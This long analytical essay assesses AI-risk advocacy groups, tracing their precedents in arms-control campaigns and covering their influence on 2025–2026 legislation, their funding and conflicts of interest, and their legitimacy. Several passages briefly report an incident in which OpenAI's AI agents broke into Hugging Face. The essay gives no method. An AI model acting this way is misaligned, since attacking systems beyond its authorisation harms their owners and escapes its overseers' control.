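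The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the campaign succeeded anyway. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told Wittner that the administration had feared the movement could weaken congressional support for its weapons and affect the 1984 election, so it had organised "a huge effort" to counter it. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan started saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

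McFarlane's account is strong evidence that the movement worried the White House and affected what Reagan said in public. It is weaker evidence that the movement caused the treaties that followed. Peace Magazine's review of Wittner's longer history, *Toward Nuclear Abolition*, calls his case for this "air-tight", which is too generous because the movement had lost momentum by 1984, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the important negotiations began. Wittner replies that Gorbachev frequently met Western campaigners and took their advice, but this gives more credit to the international movement than to the American freeze.

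The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* summarises an event on Wittner's work at which two commentators accepted that the movement had some influence. David Patterson, a historian, thought it was one of several important factors. Stan Riveles, a retired arms-control negotiator, pointed out that officials could influence the public too. For example, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which both sides would give up their medium-range missiles, because his advisers expected the Soviets to refuse. The offer was meant to win public support for deploying American missiles in Europe.

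Reagan made this offer in November 1981. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* reports that until about the end of that year, the White House was more concerned about European protests than American ones, which is another reason not to credit the freeze with the offer. Gorbachev later accepted the idea, and a 1987 treaty abolished the missiles. European protesters can therefore claim some credit for the treaty, although the offer was meant to defeat them and the treaty also depended on Gorbachev, a leader nobody had expected.

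Wittner also compares periods and finds that governments showed more restraint each of the three times anti-nuclear feeling rose after 1945. But hydrogen-bomb tests in the 1950s could have frightened officials as well as the public. The comparison would be more convincing if it included times when protest was strong and nothing frightening had happened, but there may not have been any.

### Landmines, nuclear weapons and killer robots

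Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to sign a ban by the end of the following year, and 122 did. Campaigners supplied evidence about injured civilians and took part in the negotiations. Axworthy had already issued his invitation when Princess Diana walked through an Angolan minefield in January 1997, an event often credited with bringing about the treaty.

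Canada's decision to negotiate the landmine treaty outside the usual United Nations process mattered at least as much as the campaign, because that process let any one country block an agreement. Many signatories no longer thought they needed mines, which also helped. America, Russia and China did not join. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, partly because of mine clearance and the end of some wars. In 2025 and 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

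The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons followed a similar strategy. It emphasised the suffering that nuclear weapons would cause and worked with sympathetic governments in a process that didn't require unanimity. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning the weapons. More than 70 have since joined, but no nuclear-armed state has. The campaign deserves credit for the treaty's existence, but nobody has shown that it led any country to give up a warhead. Supporters hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons shameful to own. An early sign of success would be countries under American nuclear protection joining, but no NATO member has.

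The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, wants a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The campaign and a United Nations human-rights expert, who called for a moratorium that same year, helped to get the subject onto the agenda quickly. Governments started discussing it in Geneva in 2014, but in a forum where one objection can stop an agreement. In December 2023, 152 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on these weapons. There was still no treaty by the end of 2025, and armies had used increasingly autonomous drones in the meantime.

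All three campaigns drew attention to the harm a weapon does to people and found governments willing to help. The largest military powers resisted in each case. Many other countries could give up landmines without feeling much less safe, but the nuclear-armed states think they depend on their weapons. Three cases are too few to prove that this difference explains the results. Even so, supporters of an AI treaty should probably worry more about governments that expect to win an AI race than about the number of countries willing to sign.

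### From the pause letter to a Californian law

No major AI company paused after the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, announced his own AI company four months later. Governments did take more interest. *Big bang, low bar* notes that officials in the White House and Downing Street had discussed existential risk before the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

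ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter, so ministers would have been asking about AI even without it. The letter more plausibly affected which questions they asked. It also remained useful to politicians such as Sanders, whose office quoted it.

Campaigners' influence is easier to trace in California, where one bill led to another. Encode and other groups sponsored SB 1047, which would have made developers of very large models prepare safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, complaining that it regulated models by size and cost without considering how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. He signed the second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

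The same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both bills, and some of the same groups sponsored them. This is good evidence that the failed campaign contributed to the law. But SB 53 left out the audits and the shutdown requirement, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, several large companies had already promised to publish safety plans. The law's main benefit is probably that companies can't quietly abandon those promises.

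Audits returned in a different form in September 2026, when California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the new law.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the organisation first wanted to raise awareness and build a coalition, and later focused on the case for a ban. ControlAI asked politicians to sign a statement that warned about superintelligence but called only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

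*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, posted by lgonza and written by a member of Torchbearer Community and a co-author, assesses ControlAI favourably. It reports that about three full-time advisers had persuaded 125 parliamentarians to sign by 5 May 2026, and that about half of the previously uncommitted politicians who had a meeting agreed. It compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and puts its speed "at or near the top". The post discloses that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and that ControlAI could comment on a draft.

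The 125 include 32 members of devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament, and roughly 46 members of the House of Lords. Counting only MPs gives a less flattering comparison:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5½ years | 35 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on EU membership) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
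| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3½ years | 118 |

ControlAI recruited supporters quickly for a tiny team with an unfamiliar subject, but other campaigns have been faster. Recruitment may also slow once the easiest supporters have signed. In late July, Fortune (2026) still put the number of supporters at "more than 125".

Signatures are an early step in ControlAI's theory of change. Later steps so far include two debates in the Lords, an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, and Sobel's bill. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says its work also led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. But ministers haven't accepted a ban. According to lgonza, official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Friends of the Earth got a climate law passed,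 which is a far better result than collecting signatures.

### What changed politics in 2026?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts received more than 170 million views. The order of events helps to show what his resignation could and couldn't have caused:

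| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 March | Sobel and other MPs propose emergency powers to shut down AI systems, in an amendment drafted with ControlAI's help |
| July | Six House members propose compulsory security audits; OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns; Sobel introduces the British bill |
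| 11 September | More than 70 British parliamentarians have called for Sobel's bill to become law |
| 23–24 September | Sanders and Casar formally introduce their bill |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

Coxon can't have inspired either ban, since Sanders and Casar had already announced theirs and a bill takes more than a day to draft. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office cited that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify the American bill. ControlAI clearly influenced the British bill, because it wrote the draft.

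Coxon's effect was to draw attention to the risk. The Korea Times reported a broader reaction than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, including from politicians who seldom said much about AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said he had read the whole thread and called it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. But Cruz was working on a bill with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, who had said in July that he had been preparing legislation "for quite a while".

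Earlier resignations with much the same message as Coxon's drew far less attention. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident and striking AI results in mathematics had made people outside the industry more willing to listen. The comparison is useful because the warning changed less than the circumstances did, but it is imperfect because senior Anthropic researchers also publicly backed Coxon within a day or so.

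Campaigners may also have helped to spread his message. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* cites a report by the news site Pirate Wires that a communications firm that has advised MIRI tried to book Coxon an interview on 9 September. Coxon had told Fox News that he hadn't worked with any third parties. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), from a partisan conservative site, adds that he told *The Washington Post* he hadn't worked with any organisation before posting, but had asked about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. Help with publicity doesn't make the warning false. A booking the next day also can't explain most of the initial surge, because nearly 76 million views came within hours.

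Three days after Coxon's warning, 70 British parliamentarians called for a ban on superintelligent AI. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, presents this as proof that things can move quickly. Some of the 70 may have been among the 125 who had already signed ControlAI's earlier statement. If so, those supporters accepted a stronger demand, which is still progress, but fewer than 70 were new supporters.

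The November elections are even harder to interpret. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined two subjects that people may care about for different reasons. Voters also passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres. Landes attributes those results mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so a vote on a data centre doesn't necessarily reflect an opinion about superintelligence.

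Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guesses that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash at the polls. He thinks the Hugging Face hacks and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The dates fit this explanation well. The campaigners mainly helped by having proposals and contacts ready when politicians became interested, much as Pugwash's scientists had an argument ready when Soviet leaders wanted a treaty.

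Congress hadn't passed any of the new AI bills by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that members of Congress still disagreed about which measures to include and whether federal rules should override state laws. A new group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign and costing at least $1 million. If it follows that model closely, it could win public support without achieving a halt.

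### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in America and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated various risks.

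The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The last column comes from the largest experiment, which repeated questions from the first two:

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
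| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the effect in the top row was clear in both experiments after correction for the number of tests. The −0.42 in the bottom row looks like distraction, but it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again. Even after reading the frightening headlines, participants remained more worried about AI's capability to cause immediate harms than about extinction.

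This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. But a participant can rate every danger highly, while a parliamentary committee has time to examine only some of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers would have to compare budgets and agendas before and after a campaign to find out.

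In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health are better at getting people to act than warnings about extinction. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect human extinction with their own lives. The data-centre votes support their argument, since residents acted on harms they could see. Coxon's posts count against it, although 170 million views don't amount to a lasting movement.

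### Does protest help?

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), people read about or watched protests for several causes. Extreme tactics such as blocking roads reduced their support for the movement because they found it harder to identify with the protesters. But *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that when one group used radical tactics, people became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement. So people who chain themselves to an AI company's doors might harm their own group while helping one that meets legislators.

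These experiments measured what people said shortly afterwards. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) studied votes. The conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, and it rained in some places but not others. Where it was dry, more people attended, and Republicans did better in the 2010 elections. Because the rain had nothing to do with local politics, the rallies probably caused the difference. None of this research concerns AI, and the Tea Party could support candidates from an existing party, which would be harder for a campaign with followers in both parties.

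### When warnings backfire

The most serious charge against early AI campaigners is that they helped to start the race they now want to stop. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had got many people interested in building general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor in the company, through a conference that MIRI's predecessor organised. OpenAI's founders presented it as safer than leaving AI to a company like Google, and some of its employees later left over safety concerns to found Anthropic.

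Altman knew what had influenced OpenAI's founding, but he may also have enjoyed teasing a critic. The warnings quite likely influenced who founded these companies, but it is much less clear that they brought powerful AI closer. Researchers at Google invented the transformer in 2017, and large technology companies had commercial reasons to develop it. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT prompted its competitors to move faster, so an extra company may have made a difference.

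Founders who worry about safety may also be more careful than the people who would have taken their place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three best scores in the AI Safety Index, though OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. An organisation that warns about a technology should at least consider who will want to build it after hearing the warning. MIRI made this problem worse early on when it planned to build Friendly AI itself, because the plan implied that the right response to the danger was to build the technology first.

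A related claim is that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investment, which then caused more worry. The large public statements about extinction came after ChatGPT's release, which fits that explanation.

Campaigns can also provoke organised opposition. In 1982 Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start the nuclear freeze campaign, but the FBI's findings didn't support this. In March 1983 he announced a plan for defences against nuclear missiles, known as Star Wars, which offered frightened voters a different solution and took momentum away from the freeze campaign. AI campaigners also face well-funded opponents. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than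 $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI.

AI safety could also become a party issue, with people opposing it because of who supports it. RedState tried to connect Coxon's publicity with "left-wing institutional money" by listing the communications firm's other clients. Most voters didn't see AI safety as a party issue in late 2026. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Campaigners have reason to preserve that agreement, because overriding a presidential veto would take Republican votes.

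## Who pays these organisations, and whom do they answer to?

Voters who hear a warning about AI or pandemics may reasonably want to know who paid for it. Most of the money in this field comes from a few people who got rich from technology.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so the couple supplied roughly four fifths of the total. Much of the money went to causes such as malaria and farm animals, but spending on technical AI safety (research on making AI systems reliable and controllable) rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

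Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute lives mostly on a gift of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin made in 2021. The Emerging Challenges Fund, which pools donations from the public, is tiny by comparison:

| Money in 2025 | Amount | Who supplied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety only | $157 million | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna, if this work follows the overall pattern |
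| Future of Life Institute, total spending | $46.2 million | Mostly Buterin |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended grants to 89 organisations | About $34 million (86% for AI) | Mainly Tallinn |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | $1.5 million | 2,171 donors |

The 2,171 donors supplied about 0.6% of the money in the table. The table leaves out other funders in the field and Coefficient Giving's grants for biosecurity and AI policy, but small donors clearly have little financial influence.

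### The gift that made an institute independent

The $665.8 million often given as the Future of Life Institute's endowment is the 2021 paper value of Buterin's gift. The institute sold the tokens for around $500 million, according to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a report from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX. Buterin had expected the institute to raise no more than $10–25 million from them.

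The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* reports that the institute spent $26.7 million on grants to other charities in 2025, 58% of its total spending. It spent more on media and outreach ($5.8 million) than on its own staff ($5 million). At its 2025 rate of total spending, $500 million would last nearly eleven years even without investment returns, so the institute hardly needs to raise money. In 2023 its new income was only $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000, according to InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative research centre.

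Buterin now says he is no longer closely aligned with the institute. He thinks that it has moved from a broad agenda on existential risk towards cultural and political advocacy about AI, and that proposals relying on safeguards inside AI models and DNA-synthesis tools are too fragile. The institute says he has no role in its decisions, and his public disagreement is good evidence for this. But because his gift was unconditional, even the largest donor can do little when he dislikes how the institute spends it.

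Most other groups can lose their funding suddenly. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune once stood at $29 billion, pledged much of it to reducing existential risk. When his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, organisations that had planned around his money had to find other funding. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz invested in the same round. He has reportedly moved much of his stake into a non-profit vehicle so that the profits will go to charity. He would not gain personally from that part of the stake, but the charity would still have a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Elon Musk, who paid for the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme, co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI. The institute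 now refuses money from governments, big technology companies and anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it lists Musk's company among those it turns down.

Some funders also have personal ties to organisations in the field. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He later married Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, and he now works there. On a smaller scale, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses in his letter that in December his wife joined the staff of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient Giving has funded since 2019. It is right to disclose such ties, which are hard to avoid in a field this small, but a funder can also keep the person concerned out of the funding decision.

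A stake in a company can bias an investor towards some proposals and against others. A ban on superintelligence would probably make shares in Anthropic worth much less, so an investor who supports one is arguing against his financial interest. The same investor could profit from safety ratings that make Anthropic look better than its rivals. Tallinn is one of five directors of the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index puts Anthropic first. Outside reviewers choose the grades, and the institute says that Tallinn is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director. It would be more reassuring if the institute also said whether he takes part in decisions about the index.

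### Do funders steer policy?

In October 2023 the news site Politico published the best-known attack on this funding, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon warned that the fellows were pushing the "AI apocalypse" to the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit AI companies with ties to the network.

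Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy also gave the established think tank RAND $15.5 million in two months of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, according to Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile commentary on Bordelon's article. In autumn 2023, Matsakis's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* found that most of the new AI policy groups in the city had links to effective altruism.

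Horizon responds that government needs the expertise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes Horizon's aim as creating a pipeline of public servants who understand technology. Outside funding for congressional fellows also has a long history, as American scientific societies have paid for them since 1973. By the end of 2023, Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association.

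Open Philanthropy listed grants in a public database with exact amounts, such as $5,423,018 for an AI governance programme at Oxford and $2,320,000 for Global Shield, which lobbies governments about catastrophic risks. Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert, which is too strong a word for its funding. But a lobbyist or voter who met a fellow in a senator's office would probably not have known who paid the fellow's salary. Offices could easily fix this by naming the funder on their websites.

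None of this shows how much difference the fellows made, because an office that already worried about AI would have been more likely to want one. Researchers could get a better answer by comparing offices that hosted a fellow with offices that asked for one but didn't get one. A funder could also have influence without giving instructions, since a fellow whose next job will probably depend on the same few donors has a reason to avoid annoying them.

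In its letter, Coefficient Giving warns against becoming a funder that thinks it has all the answers and treats the groups it supports almost like subcontractors. This is easier to avoid when a group has several funders. If each funder has a 20% chance of dropping a group that criticises it, a group with one funder has a 20% chance of losing all its funding. With ten funders who decide independently, the chance is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. In practice funders talk to each other, so the benefit is smaller, but it is still large.

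### Do the warnings help the biggest companies?

Critics also say that frightening people about extinction leads to rules that only big companies can afford to follow. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng argued this in 2023, when he accused some large companies of stoking fear to avoid competing with freely available models.

A fixed licence fee does burden small companies more than large ones. A £5 million licence would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with sales of £10 billion, and all the revenue of a start-up with sales of £5 million. But legislators can exempt small developers, as California did by applying its 2025 law only to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. OpenAI also opposed the stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which is hard to explain if strict safety rules benefited the company.

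A company may welcome a mild law and fight a strict one, so the charge is more convincing against some proposals than others. It is plausible against a costly licensing system with no exemptions, but makes little sense against the American bill to ban superintelligence, which would pause the most advanced companies' main work.

### A narrow ideology?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who co-wrote the history of the field's three waves, think the problems go beyond funding. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group together seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the promise of a technological utopia inspired the race to build general AI, and that the race harms people now, including badly paid data labellers. They want engineers to build systems with a defined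 purpose, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

The historical part of this argument can't show whether the warnings are true, because a belief with disreputable origins can still be correct. People who aren't transhumanists can also worry about a mail-order virus. The bundle also groups people who want to halt AI with people who want to speed it up, and support for a halt has spread well beyond the bundle. The endorsers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute organised in 2026, include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, a national teachers' union and a congress of Christian leaders.

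Gebru and Torres have a stronger case on priorities. Someone who thinks it would be a disaster if humanity never became "posthuman", as Bostrom did in 2002, will rank dangers differently from someone who only wants people to survive. Gebru and Torres's practical advice is close to MIRI's, even though MIRI belongs to the intellectual tradition they attack. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict general AI but not specialised tools.

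### Cremer and Kemp's complaint

A similar criticism came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, of the Cambridge centre, argued that existential risk research relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share. If a small group with unusual values decides which risks are worth taking, it makes that choice for everyone. They were especially worried that fear of extinction could be used to justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might go extinct from the ethics of why that would be bad, and they wanted ordinary people to have more say over both the risks and the remedies.

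The public can be consulted in more depth than a quick poll allows. A randomly chosen panel of citizens could spend several weekends questioning experts from both sides before giving its opinion. The usual objection to consulting the public is that it tends to neglect unlikely disasters, and that future people can't vote. But experts have biases too, and they disagreed badly in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

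When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over it. Some senior researchers had tried to stop its publication, she said, and colleagues had feared that it would cost them and their institutions funding. This is one side's account, and some of the people who advised against publishing may have thought it was a poor paper. But when most of the money comes from a few people, an ambitious young researcher may withhold criticism for fear of how they would react, even if no donor has made a threat.

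### What Bliss found among the lawyers

John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, studied how some people in the field handle dissent and accountability. His *Existential Advocacy* (2024) reports on 53 interviews with lawyers and other advocates who worked full-time for 18 organisations. He also spent five months observing the Legal Priorities Project, a non-profit that students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded in 2020. He sat in on 59 of its online meetings and read internal documents.

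Most lawyers who work for social change start with a cause they care about, or with people who want their help. The advocates in this study tried to start without one and choose the cause where they could do the most good. They asked how many people a problem affected and how badly, whether anyone else was already working on it, and whether they could do anything about it. Then they worked backwards from the goal to the next practical step, comparing each option with doing nothing. For example, the Legal Priorities Project debated at length whether its comments on a United Nations declaration about future generations would make any difference. It moved its attention from engineered pandemics to AI when politicians became more interested in AI.

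The advocates found it much harder to say whom they answered to. They wanted to protect future people, who can't instruct a lawyer or dismiss one, so some doubted that they could claim to represent them at all. Others said that future people would at least want their basic needs met and their options kept open, which is reasonable but leaves a lot undecided. One participant proposed "internal accountability", meaning that advocates would answer to their own moral reasoning and their commitment to doing the most good. This is a weak safeguard, since people are poor judges of their own mistakes.

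They disagreed about how far they were accountable to people alive today. One advocate called it "almost irresponsible" to follow the prevailing values of present-day people, because people tend to ignore unlikely dangers. Most thought they were also accountable to the living. Some reminded themselves of this by noting that the $5,000 spent on an event could have saved a child's life. They also admitted that the field had too many white men and too few people from poorer countries, and that some diplomats from those countries distrusted its proposals. One member of the project taught a course for about sixty law students in Nairobi. Some first thought longtermism "almost ridiculous" in a country with so much poverty, but in a survey at the end they gave people in the far future the highest priority. The teacher ran the survey himself, so some may have given the answer they thought he wanted.

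Bliss found far more open disagreement in these meetings than he was used to in universities. Members asked for counterarguments, praised colleagues for changing their minds and distrusted anyone who sounded too certain. His account and Cremer's could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a group can welcome arguments about its next project and still react badly to a paper that might frighten off its donors. Bliss also mostly watched people who had chosen to stay, so he would have missed anyone who had left because of how colleagues treated them.

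He also discloses that he came to agree that existential risk matters, joined the project's strategy discussions and let participants comment on a draft. He says his good relationship with them probably affected some of his interpretations.

The advocates told Bliss that they often played down uncertainty with policymakers, who they said don't like hearing about it. Politicians need short answers, but they also need to know whether an estimate of 10% could easily be 0.1%. A group that is careful about uncertainty in private but leaves it out in public is withholding information that policymakers would want.

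### Subpoenas and political committees

Companies have also put pressure on these groups. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home. OpenAI sought his private messages with Californian legislators and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, the state's AI safety bill.

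OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. This was a fair question for groups that had taken a position on the lawsuit, as Encode had by filing a court brief. Encode denied taking money from Musk. But OpenAI could have asked about funding without asking for messages about a state bill. A subpoena can damage a small organisation even if it turns up nothing. The head of the Midas Project, another of the seven, said the subpoena had made his group almost impossible to insure.

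Both sides also spent money on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's AI safety law. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave it $20 million.

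These figures come from early in the campaign and don't show what each side eventually spent. Anthropic, an AI company, became a major donor on the side of regulation, so the contest isn't simply between industry and its critics. Its support is useful to people who want audits and safety plans but awkward for those who want to stop its work altogether, and a candidate who depends on that support may hesitate to back a ban.

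### Three grounds for legitimacy

Legitimacy means the grounds on which an organisation may claim to speak or decide for people who did not choose it. A trade union's legitimacy comes from representation, because its members elect its leaders and can remove them. A court's comes from procedure, because it follows published rules, hears both sides and gives reasons. An unelected mountain-rescue team's comes from results, as long as it brings people down alive. An organisation can be strong on one of these grounds and weak on another.

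The Future of Life Institute does poorly on representation. The public doesn't elect its five directors. More than a million people had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration by September 2026, but that is only about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and signing it doesn't give anyone a vote on what the institute does next. A poll released with the institute's 2025 statement is better evidence that many people share its view. In that poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. But the poll covered only one country, and a prohibition would affect the whole world.

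Its procedure is better, because the institute publishes its tax return and conflict-of-interest policy and has its finances independently audited every year. But outsiders have no formal way to object to its policy positions, which its staff develop and its directors check against its mission. Its results are the hardest to judge. No major company paused when the institute asked, and if no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether its work was the reason.

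These weaknesses would matter more if the institute could impose a ban. It can only ask for one, and the authority for it would come from the legislature that passed it. Anyone in a democracy is entitled to make a proposal, but spending $5.8 million a year on media and outreach gets some proposals much more attention than others.

IBBIS, the standard-setter for DNA screening, isn't representative either, because the scientists who order DNA didn't choose it. Its interviews with researchers in 15 African countries were useful consultation, but the interviewees had no power over its decisions. It does better on procedure, since anyone can inspect its screening software, and a supplier that dislikes the software can use SecureDNA's instead. This openness has a limit, because a full list of what the software misses would be an information hazard.

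IBBIS's strongest claim concerns results, because tests like NIST's can measure how well a screening tool works. No comparable test exists for a campaign against superintelligence. But the red-team study showed that the public needs more than sequence recognition.

A standard also needs better procedures once it becomes compulsory. When the new American policy requires many suppliers to screen orders, a scientist whose harmless order is refused will want an explanation and a way to get the decision corrected. A quick, free appeal to someone outside the company would cost little and would most help researchers at small or unfamiliar institutions, whom suppliers are most likely to distrust.

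## By what criteria should one organisation be judged?

An organisation can publish its accounts, listen to complaints and still do nothing to reduce a risk. Anyone deciding whether to fund one or take its advice should ask about results as well as legitimacy. Eight criteria cover most of what matters, and for each there is a document or fact that would go a long way towards an answer:

| Criterion | What would settle it |
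| --- | --- |
| A stated threat | A written account of what could go wrong, and of which layer of defence the group strengthens |
| A mechanism that could work | A theory of change in which outside experts can't find a broken step |
| Evidence for the mechanism | A test that the group could have failed, such as a trial or a red-team study |
| Counterfactual impact | Dated records of who proposed what, or a comparison with a place where the group wasn't active |
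| Cost | Audited accounts and staff numbers, divided by programme |
| Possible harm | A written assessment of how the work could backfire, and an example of something the group decided not to do |
| Openness about money and methods | A list of large donors, published methods, and a reason for anything withheld |
| A record of correcting errors | A dated list of mistakes, and a programme that changed because of one |

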